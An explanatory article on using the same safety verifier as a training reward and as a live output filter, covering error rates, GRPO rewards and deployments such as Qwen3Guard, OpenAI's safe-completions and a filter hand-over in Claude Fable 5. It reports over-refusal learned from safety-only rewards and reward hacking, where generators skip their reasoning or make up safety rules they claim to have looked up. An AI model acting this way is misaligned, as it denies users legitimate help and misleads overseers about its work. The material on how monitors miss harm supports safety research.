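# Using the same safety verifiers to train AI models and to filter their outputs: benefits, costs and failures

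## What a safety verifier is and where it can be used

A safety verifier is a program or model that scores the output of an AI model as harmful or harmless. The model being scored is called the generator, and is usually a large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot. During training, the score serves as a reward, and the training program adjusts the generator to make outputs with good scores more likely. During deployment, when the public can use the generator, the verifier serves as a filter, and its score determines whether an output reaches the user. A developer who uses one verifier for both jobs saves the work of building a second, but any mistake in that verifier then affects both training and filtering.

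Suppose a chatbot is asked for an email that poses as a bank and gets the recipient to hand over her password. In training, this request comes from a file of prompts instead of a live user. The generator writes, say, eight responses. Four are refusals, one explains how to recognise such emails, and three contain the scam email. The verifier scores each response, and the training program then slightly changes the generator's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the refusals and the explanation more likely and the scam less likely. This change lasts after the responses are discarded, and it carries over to some degree to requests that were not in the file.

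In a live conversation, the generator writes one response to the same request. If the verifier scores that response as harmful, the service shows a refusal instead; otherwise the user gets the email. The generator's weights don't change, so if someone sends the request again, the generator may well write the scam again, and the verifier has to catch it again.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has described how it checks safety both when training its reasoning model R1 and when filtering the model's answers. For training, it built a safety scorer from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). On its own chat service, a program compares each user query with a list of sensitive keywords after every round of conversation. If the program finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, which checks the answer against eleven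 written standards. The service retracts answers that fail. It does not review answers to queries that contain none of the keywords, even if those answers are harmful.

Safety training at first relied on human annotators, who compared pairs of responses, and a model trained on their choices supplied the reward. OpenAI has replaced part of this work with written rules since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, according to its paper *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. By 2026, developers could pay per call to use a commercial safety judge. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested one, Jev, as a training reward in *Jev-as-a-Reward*.

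### Kinds of verifier

Written rules are the oldest kind of safety verifier. A keyword list, for example, reports whether a text contains a match. OpenAI's rules are more elaborate. A fixed language model reads the response and marks short statements about it as true or false, such as that it apologises briefly or that it is judgmental towards the user. A linear formula, with weights fitted to a small set of examples, then combines those marks into a score. Such rules can grade tone as well as harm, so a refusal that lectures the user scores lower than a plain one.

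A trained classifier takes in the request and the response and returns a label or a probability. It learns from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a traditional classifier learns the written policy only indirectly, from labels that people assigned while following it. Changing the policy therefore requires new labels and retraining. Most classifiers return one of two labels, though some, like the open Qwen3Guard family, add a third for controversial cases.

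Judge models take the policy as an input, so a developer can change the policy by editing its text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, receive a policy and a piece of content, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. They are slower than classifiers, which can also be more accurate when trained on tens of thousands of good labels. Jev is between a classifier and a judge model. It receives a fixed yes-or-no question together with the request and the response, and returns only the probability that the answer is yes.

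Reward models, which come from the training side, take a request and a response and return a single score. DeepSeek-AI made its reward models by adding an output for this score to a language model. Its helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, so its scores show only whether one response is better than another. Its safety model was trained on single responses labeled safe or unsafe. A reward model trained this way differs from a classifier mainly in how it is used.

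A probe reads no text. Its input is the generator's activations, the intermediate numbers that the generator computes while it processes text, and its output is a score. The simplest probe multiplies the activations $x_j$ at each of the $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) by a learned list of weights $w$ and takes the average:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

The generator computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports probes with fewer than 0.2% of the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model they read. It gives their F1 score as 99% on one benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others. F1 combines the share of harmful content a verifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Such wide variation between benchmarks is a reason to distrust any single accuracy figure for a verifier.

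### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most verifiers return a score, often an estimated probability of harm. A filter turns this score into a decision using a threshold, the score above which the verifier counts an output as harmful. Two error rates then describe the verifier's performance. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that it passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The invented counts below are for a batch of 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful.

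| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 810 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 27 | 873 | 15% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 40% | 1% |

Every row uses the same verifier. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but also blocks more harmless ones. Only a better verifier can reduce both missed harm and wrongly blocked outputs.

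The best row depends on how common harm is. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 outputs contain 100 harmful ones. At the rates in the middle row, the verifier catches 85 of them and also flags 2,997 harmless outputs, so about 97% of its flags would be wrong. Google DeepMind faced this problem when it built probes to detect when users ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. These probes read the user's request before the model produces any output. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. A false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, counted for less than a miss.

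The error rates reflect those choices. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.71% of the harmless look-alikes. It missed 8.58% of short attack requests and 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. So even at a fixed threshold, the miss and false-alarm rates depend on the mix of text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same problem with simpler probes for harmful requests. A threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

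A verifier's errors can also be heavily one-sided. When Lee and colleagues compared Jev with human labels, it gave 30 of 267 harmful responses a harm probability of 0.07 or less. A system that sends only doubtful cases to a second judge would let these responses through. Jev never flagged a harmless response with comparable confidence. Counting more responses as doubtful cut the confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but it would have sent 63% of all responses to the second judge.

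### Why mathematics has near-exact verifiers and harmfulness does not

Much of the recent success of reinforcement learning comes from tasks where a program can check the answer. For a mathematics problem with a known result, the generator writes its final answer in a marked place and a short rule compares it with the answer key. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that at least 99% of the answers such rules accept are correct. But the rules also reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average, often because of notation, as when the key has 0.5 and the response has 1/2. On a standard set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, while a language model in the same role accepted 33.6% of them. In safety, the equivalent of accepting a wrong answer is a miss.

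Even in mathematics, an exact verifier can't check everything. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement captures the intended problem.

Harmfulness has no answer key. A swindler could use the fake bank email to commit a crime, and a bank could use the same text to train its staff. Policies also differ on what to forbid. The standards that DeepSeek-AI applies to live answers forbid predictions of a stock market crash within the next six months, which few people would consider harmful. R1 lost points on HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, for supplying the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", because the benchmark counts copyright violations as harm. Qwen Team (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, compared several classifiers across public datasets and found that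 one of them, WildGuard, agreed well with the labels in one dataset but was far too strict for another. The results differed because the people who labeled the two datasets had different standards for harm.

A safety verifier can therefore be wrong in two ways. It can misapply its policy, or it can correctly apply a policy that doesn't describe the harm people care about. Gupta and Joshi make this distinction for graders that use written criteria, and note that a better judge fixes only the first problem. In one study of medical answers that they cite, a strong judge did not become less reliable at applying its criteria as training went on, but judges working without the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

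### One step of reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes the training cycle as "sample, grade, update". In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, the generator (in this setting also called the policy) writes a group of responses to one prompt. Each response is a rollout. The verifier turns each rollout into a reward $r_i$, and the program computes how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's spread:

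$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The verifier might assign harm probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05 to four rollouts for the bank email. If the reward is one minus the probability of harm, the rewards are 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, with an average of 0.5. The values of $A$ are then about −1.06, −0.94, +0.94 and +1.06. The program shifts the weights to make the last two rollouts more likely and the first two less likely. Lee and colleagues used 8 rollouts for each of 32 prompts per step, for 300 steps, so one short run required 76,800 verdicts.

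The calculation above uses no threshold, but a developer can add one, giving a reward of 1 when the probability of harm is below 0.5 and 0 when it is above. If every rollout in a group then passes, the generator learns nothing from that group, because every reward equals the average. With raw probabilities, four refusals that score 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99 still produce values of −1 and +1, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. The generator then learns from differences that may just be noise in the verifier.

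Repeated over hundreds of steps, this procedure can carry the generator a long way from its starting point, towards whatever text scores best. The KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, puts a price on that distance. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, gives the quantity that the program maximises as the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

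Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi$ is the generator being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes distance from that copy. To estimate the distance, the program samples responses from the current generator and measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely each one is under that generator than under the frozen copy.

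The optimal generator under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\beta = 1$, this makes a response with reward 1 about 2.7 times more likely relative to a response with reward 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. Lee and colleagues, in their main runs, and DeepSeek-AI both set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the factor $e^{1000}$ and the low-scoring response's probability effectively zero. Real runs stop far short of that optimum, but a penalty this small does little to restrain a generator once it produces responses that the verifier wrongly approves. DeepSeek also replaced the frozen copy with the latest generator every 400 steps, so its penalty slowed the generator's drift but did not limit how far it could drift in total.

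Many developers now leave the penalty out. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 models trained without it, and says its role has shrunk partly because checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than learned ones. That reason does not apply to a harmfulness score, which is learned and has all the errors described above.

### Three senses of "the same verifier"

In the strictest sense, using the same verifier means running identical weights in training and in the output filter. Given the same text and the same policy, the verifier returns the same score, so a scam email that earned a high reward in training will also pass the filter, unless the live threshold is stricter. But a commercial judge can change between the training run and the launch. In Jev's case the change was slight. Lee and colleagues found that two successive versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of test items,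 depending on the dataset, and made 30 and 29 confident misses. With a probe, training changes the generator, and so alters the activations that the probe reads. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes fitted to a base model ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well on two later versions of it, even though the relevant direction in the activations had turned by up to 35 degrees. However, neither version had trained against the probe, which would be a harder test.

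In a looser sense, the "same" verifier can be a large judge used in training and a smaller or faster related model used in deployment. Slow verdicts are less of a problem in training than when a user is waiting. The Qwen Team publishes such a pair. One variant scores complete responses, and the team used it as a reward. The other checks a response token by token as the generator writes it. Models trained on similar data probably share many mistakes, and the faster one may add some of its own. Developers have to run both on the same outputs to measure how many mistakes they share.

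In the loosest sense of reuse, training and filtering share only the written policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the generator the text of the company's safety policies and also gives those policies to the reward model that scores it. A developer could give the same text to a model that judges outputs in deployment. Different models may misapply a policy in different places, so the filter may catch some of what the reward model missed. But if the policy omits scam emails that pose as a bank, every model that follows it faithfully will let them through. DeepSeek's arrangement for R1 counts as reuse in this sense at most, and only to the extent that the guidelines behind its 106,000 training labels agree with the eleven standards that V3 applies to live answers.

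## Using the verifier as a reward in training

A reward that measures only safety tends to teach a generator to refuse. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so a safety verifier almost always passes it, even when the request was harmless. Much of the work of designing a safety reward is limiting over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Developers do this by adding a score for helpfulness, penalising refusals, or including harmless prompts on which a refusal counts as a failure.

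### Two rewards for one generator

In an experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team trained the same generator once with a safety-only reward and once with a combined one. The generator was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The verifier was a Qwen3Guard model of the same size that scores complete responses. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $t$ and final answer $y$, the guard-only reward was

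$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the guard labels both } t \text{ and } y \text{ Safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The guard can also return Controversial or Unsafe, and both gave a reward of 0. The reasoning had to pass too, so a generator that drafted the scam email in its reasoning and then refused in its answer also got 0.

Under this reward, a refusal earns 1 whatever the request. An explanation of how to recognise scam emails can also earn 1, but it has to describe how such emails work, so the guard may label it Controversial. Refusing therefore earns the reward more reliably than explaining.

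The training prompts did not counter this. The team took them from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team dropped every prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because the model can't learn from equal rewards. That left 6,700 samples for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with reasoning. None was a harmless request, so the generator never trained on a case where refusing was wrong.

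The hybrid reward brings in a helpfulness score $h(x,y)$ from a separate reward model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ h(x,y)) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\ h(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Qwen3Guard labels refusals as well as harm, so its labels determine which line applies. Because the formula takes a minimum, an unsafe response can never get more than −10 and a refusal can never get more than −5, however highly the helpfulness model rates them. Suppose that model gives the scam email 4, a refusal 1 and the explanation 2. The rewards are then −10, −5 and 2, so training favours the explanation. If a group contains only scams and refusals, training favours the refusals. The cap also gives the same reward of −5 to a considerate refusal with a helpfulness score of 1 and a curt one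 with a score of −3, so training doesn't push the generator towards the considerate one.

The results for direct answers were as follows.

| Generator | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refused, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before safety training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so most refusals would be correct. But if the refusal rate covers the whole set, the guard-only model's 96.6% is about 2,135 refusals, which must include at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, or 64%. The hybrid model refused only about 117 prompts in total. It therefore responded to at least 1,883 harmful prompts without refusing, and WildGuard still passed nearly everything it wrote. The results were similar with reasoning switched on, with refusal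 rates of 95.2% under the guard-only reward and 6.2% under the hybrid one.

The Qwen Team also checked whether safety training had damaged other abilities. On Arena-Hard, which compares answers to difficult everyday requests, the hybrid model with reasoning won 16.6% of comparisons, up from 13.7% before training, while the guard-only model fell to 11.7%. But on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the hybrid model dropped from 55.9% to 51.2%, and the guard-only model to 53.1%. The team describes the hybrid model as retaining high general capability. Some of its drop on GPQA may be noise, since the results table gives no margins of error, but the drop is a reason to test reasoning ability after safety training, as well as harm and refusals.

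### Why the two judges disagree

Training had pushed the generator towards answers that Qwen3Guard approves, so a high score from Qwen3Guard would show that the optimisation had worked, but would be weak evidence that the answers were harmless. Citing the risk of "metric hack", the Qwen Team measured the finished models' safety with two other verifiers: WildGuard, a classifier from a different group, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge.

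WildGuard and Qwen3-235B agree almost perfectly on the guard-only model, because refusals leave little room for disagreement. On the hybrid model, WildGuard classifies 1.9% of responses as unsafe and Qwen3-235B classifies 13.5% as unsafe. The gap is partly due to Qwen3-235B being stricter, since even before safety training it found harm in 52.5% of responses, compared with 35.3% for WildGuard. But that initial difference doesn't explain why training removed about 95% of the harm that WildGuard detects and only about 74% of the harm that Qwen3-235B detects.

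Small classifiers may make similar mistakes about answers that engage with a harmful request without fully complying, so a model trained against one would score better with another than with a large judge. Alternatively, Qwen3-235B may reject partial answers that most people would accept. The hybrid formula might also have contributed, since the team does not specify whether its −10 ceiling applies to Controversial responses. Without human labels for these responses, it is unclear which judge is more accurate. Qwen3-235B is also not fully independent of Qwen3Guard, because another version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. A developer who measured only with WildGuard would have reported a nearly perfect model and had no reason to investigate further.

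### The same kind of reward on other generators

A guard-only reward can make a model safer without making it refuse nearly every request. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to train agents, which are models that act through software tools such as web search and file access. A complete response received a reward of 1 if the guard judged it safe and −1 if not, and an unfinished one received −0.5. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score across four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 26.0%, while the score on ordinary tool use fell only from 83.7% to 79.2%. Results for Qwen3-14B were similar.

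The same reward ruined a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Its tool-use score fell from 68.4% to 0.0% because it repeated itself or stopped calling tools, and this happened in all three runs. Yet its risk score of 20.7% was lower than that of any GLM version that still worked. An agent that does nothing causes very little harm, so a safety score can't reveal this failure.

Loye and colleagues got better results with a reward that had four parts: the choice of tools, the inputs passed to them, the final response, and helpfulness. Each part is a set of yes-or-no criteria specific to the task. Ordinary programs check all the criteria except whether the response is a refusal, which needs a judge model. This reward cut Qwen3-8B's risk score to 15.9%, with tool use at 79.5%. GLM-4.7-Flash kept working, and its risk score fell from 37.1% to 28.2%.

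Even with this more detailed reward, the researchers had to subtract 0.6 whenever the reasoning before the final response was empty, because a generator can skip its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. This is a form of reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without improving what the developer wanted. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar fix to a reward based on Qwen3Guard. The generator was supposed to look up safety rules with a tool, but it sometimes made up rules and wrote as if it had looked them up, so the new reward gave such responses 0.

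### Written rules and human preferences

OpenAI had encountered over-refusal earlier, with a reward model trained on human preferences. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that a generator trained against this reward model refused every harmless prompt in their test set and got a perfect score for safety. They traced the problem to the annotators' comparisons. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts included a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers. The faulty safety data made up only 1% of its training data.

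Their alternative was to add the score from OpenAI's written rules to the output of a reward model that measures only helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the response, and each $\phi_i$ is usually the probability that a grading model gives to one of the rules' true-or-false statements. To set the weights $w_i$, the researchers took pairs of responses in which the rules rank $c_a$ above $c_b$ and minimised the average of

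$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

This quantity reaches zero only when the better response scores at least one point higher. The rules rank responses according to the type of request. For the scam email, a plain refusal ranks highest and the email itself lowest. For a question about how to report a scam, an answer ranks highest and a refusal lowest. A guard-only reward doesn't make this distinction. The rules can make it only because a separate moderation model has already sorted the prompts into types.

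Mu and colleagues compared three generators on a public set of prompts. Researchers from the team judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training reward | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety preferences, after correction | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

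The rules recovered 12 points of harmless answers but lowered safety by just under 3 points. On a larger internal test with automatic grading, they recovered about 10.5 points and lowered safety by 5. The grading model also has to be accurate. On hand-labelled examples, the largest one judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

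Sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse causes trouble when the same information has both good and bad uses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example from OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. They asked it for the same technical details about remotely igniting a pyrotechnic mixture, using a neutral wording and a more suspicious one. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the other.

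Their method, safe-completion training, scores only what the generator writes. One reward model gives the response a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, with 0 for a serious violation of the policy and intermediate values for minor ones. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The helpfulness score gives credit for doing what the user asked and for offering something else useful, such as a safe alternative or a clear reason for declining. In the bank email example, a response that writes the scam might get $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with $h = 0.2$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.2, and a refusal that explains how banks run authorised phishing tests might earn 0.6. Unlike the ceiling in the Qwen hybrid reward, the product gives good refusals a higher reward than poor ones.

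Multiplying the two scores also lets higher helpfulness make up for lower safety. A response with a minor violation, at $s = 0.8$ and $h = 1$, gets a reward of 0.8, while a fully compliant response with $h = 0.7$ gets only 0.7. The researchers say they aim to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but this formula enforces the policy strictly only where $s$ is close to 0.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with refusals and one with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe responses scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal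 acts, though the researchers think those extra failures were mostly mild.

The model trained with the verifier reward gave safe responses 90% of the time, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, according to outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These ratings matter because the reviewers applied their own standards, while the automatic graders apply the same kind of written policy as the reward.

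OpenAI adopted the method for its GPT-5 models. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the safety method, but the method also led to milder failures in the controlled comparison.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a later benchmark that keeps the task fixed and varies the apparent intent of the person asking, suggests that the sensitivity to wording persists. Models that looked safe on average still changed their behaviour after small paraphrases, and some gave abstract answers that were unsafe even without operational detail.

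### Beam and the balance of training prompts

The company Reflection gives figures for each stage of safety training in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters, and its weights are public. During reinforcement learning, a judge model classified each response to a safety prompt as an answer, a refusal, or a pivot, which declines the request but helps with a different goal, such as prevention. Refusals and pivots passed on harmful requests, and answers passed on harmless ones.

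After this stage, refusals and pivots on harmful requests rose by 8.3% and answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%, both relative to the model before it. Reflection then trained the final model to imitate two teachers, the safety-trained model and another trained for general ability. That stage lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the preceding stage, the net effect was about 3.5% more refusal of harmful requests and 1.6% less compliance with harmless ones. The final model refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Many of the harmless requests were in grey areas, so ordinary users should see far fewer refusals than the 81.5% figure implies.

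The mix of prompts may explain part of the loss during reinforcement learning. Reflection used five harmful prompts for every harmless one, so most of its safety prompts rewarded declining, but it did not test other ratios. It found that increasing the model's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method, cut over-refusal by 48.7% and the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%. A larger model can apparently learn a finer distinction between harmful and harmless requests from the same reward.

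Beam's reward treats partial answers very differently from safe-completion training. Reflection's evaluation uses nearly the same scoring rule as the reward, and under it even a response that addresses a harmful request only in general terms counts as answering it and fails. Reflection calls the rule conservative and acknowledges that some of these responses are safe. Because its scoring rule is so close to the reward's, the evaluation is also less independent than the Qwen Team's, although human annotators agreed with the judge on 91.5% of 600 responses.

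Several groups have since treated harmless prompts separately. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) puts most weight on safety for harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, it takes the minimum across scores, so a very safe but useless answer can't score well. It applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) adds harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and rewards the generator for reasoning about safety and concluding that it should answer.

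*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses opposing rewards within a single response to teach the generator to think through a risky request, including its innocent interpretations, and still give a safe answer. The Qwen guard-only reward, by contrast, gives no credit for a safe answer if the reasoning before it looks unsafe. Whether a developer should penalize unsafe reasoning may depend on who can read that reasoning.

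### What training gives that a filter cannot

Once training is over, the verifier no longer has to run. Users get the generator's answer without waiting for a second model to check it, and the developer doesn't pay for a check on every message. The saving is smaller for generators that learn to reason about safety before they answer, because that reasoning takes some time.

Training can also teach the generator to write an explanation that the user might find useful, if the reward gives credit for it. A filter that blocks the scam email can only replace it with a standard refusal. The Qwen hybrid model and OpenAI's safe-completion models both learned to give such explanations where a model trained only for safety would have refused.

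A training judge can also have information that a live filter lacks. Reflection labelled its prompts as harmful or harmless in advance, and for requests that disguise their purpose, it also showed the judge the undisguised request. The generator must learn to respond well without this information, but the reward it learns from is more accurate. The same judge used as a live filter would have to work without this information, and its error rates would probably rise.

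The learned behaviour also stays in the weights. Anyone can download Beam and run it without a filter on hardware that Reflection doesn't control. The same is true of the hybrid-trained Qwen model, released by the Qwen Team as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. A page for it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, nielsr's *Improve model card*, lists commands for running it locally. In these settings the safety training may be the only protection, although people who have the weights can also retrain them.

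### Slow changes and missing prompts

Correcting a trained behaviour takes much longer than correcting a filter. Mu and colleagues found that some annotators favoured responses to people at risk of self-harm that gave a US telephone helpline, which is no use to people elsewhere. Fixing this in a reward learned from preferences means collecting new labels, training a new reward model and training the generator again. Written rules shorten the early steps, since the researchers could refit the rules' weights on a laptop in minutes, but users see no difference until the generator is retrained with reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained a generator using a reward model based on outdated safety data, and it refused too much. Adding rules for the current policy and retraining reduced its over-refusal by 10% and made it safer. A developer who has released the generator's weights can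 publish a better version, but can't update the copies that people already have.

The other weakness is that the generator learns only from the prompts it sees in training. A verifier might judge a type of harm perfectly and still not affect how the generator handles it, if no training prompt elicits that harm. Developers also discard prompts to save compute, as the Qwen Team did when all eight responses to a prompt got the same verdict, and as Reflection did with tasks that Beam already handled reliably. This concentrates training on cases where the generator is inconsistent. But it can also remove a prompt for which all eight responses were unsafe, so the generator has to learn the right response from other prompts and may not learn it at all.

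## Filtering live outputs and the harmless requests it blocks

A filter checks every live exchange, including kinds of request that never came up in training, and a developer can change its threshold or policy without retraining the generator. But nearly all live traffic is harmless, so even a filter with a very low false-alarm rate usually flags more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. The harm from these false alarms depends largely on what the service does after a flag.

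### What a filter can read

A request filter runs before the generator writes anything, so if it blocks a request for a scam email, no harmful text can leak. But the filter has to predict what the generator would have written. A generator with good safety training might have explained how to recognise scam emails, and blocking the request deprives the user of that explanation.

An answer filter checks the text the model actually wrote, usually together with the request, so it doesn't have to predict the answer. A verifier used as a training reward takes the same inputs, which makes this the easiest kind of filter for a developer to also use in training. The drawback is that the user must either wait for the verdict or read unchecked text.

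Public datasets are also less consistent in how they label requests than in how they label answers, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The Qwen Team suspects that some datasets label borderline requests safe on the assumption that the answer will be safe, while others label them unsafe. The team's own classifier lets the operator count its Controversial label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a set of requests with strict labels, the 4-billion-parameter version has an F1 score of 90.8% in strict mode and 76.3% in loose mode. On a more permissively labeled set from OpenAI, it scores higher in loose mode, at 80.7%, than in strict mode, at 68.3%.

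Some harm is visible only across a whole conversation, as in the multi-turn attacks that the Gemini probes often missed. But a filter that reads more text has more chances to raise a false alarm. According to Anthropic's Claude help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters on Fable 5 check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A user who asks for a summary of a web page can therefore trigger a block because of words somebody else wrote.

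### What can follow a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to show a standard refusal instead of the answer. If the answer is already appearing on the screen, the service can stop it midway and can also remove the text already shown, as DeepSeek's chat service does. Removal doesn't help much if the user has already read or copied the text.

The service can also discard the flagged answer and ask the generator for another one. Suppose three in eight answers to the bank email request contain the scam, and the filter has a miss rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. If the service blocks flagged answers, the scam gets through in 5.6% of requests (0.375 × 0.15), and 33.8% of requests end in a block. If it keeps resampling until an answer passes, every request gets an answer, but the scam gets through in 8.5% of requests because each new attempt may produce a scam that the filter misses.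 Limiting the number of attempts keeps this rate between 5.6% and 8.5%.

Alternatively, a second model can rewrite the flagged answer, which works best when developers train the two models together. The service can also send the request to a weaker model instead, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

### The hand-over in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). When they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the service tells the user. Anthropic argued in its launch announcement that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal.

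Handing a flagged request to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. If Opus can't help much with a serious cyberattack, it can safely answer most ambiguous requests, and someone whose request was flagged by mistake still gets a decent answer. This doesn't work for the bank email, which almost any language model can write, so the weaker model needs its own safety training or filter. Opus has its own safety systems, which sometimes block the request a second time.

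At launch, Anthropic reported that hand-overs happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It did not report how many were mistakes, though it acknowledged the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. A session can contain many requests, so the share of individual requests handed over was probably lower. The rate also varied widely between users. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus, so a biologist could expect a hand-over in almost any working session, while a novelist might never see one.

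One flag can affect the rest of a conversation, because after a hand-over the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another hand-over, since the filter still checks the flagged message. If users turn automatic switching off, a flag instead pauses the conversation, and they can reword the message. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up the hand-over themselves. Until they do, a flag produces a response with a normal success code and a field giving the reason the response stopped. A program that checks only for errors would miss that field.

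False alarms can also cost money. When a filter stops an answer midway, Anthropic charges for the input and for the text produced up to that point. When a filter blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges if the flag is for biology, distillation or the development of large language models, but not if it is for cybersecurity. Anthropic says it charges for those three categories to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters, and that they had the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026, which implies that its cybersecurity filter raises false alarms more often.

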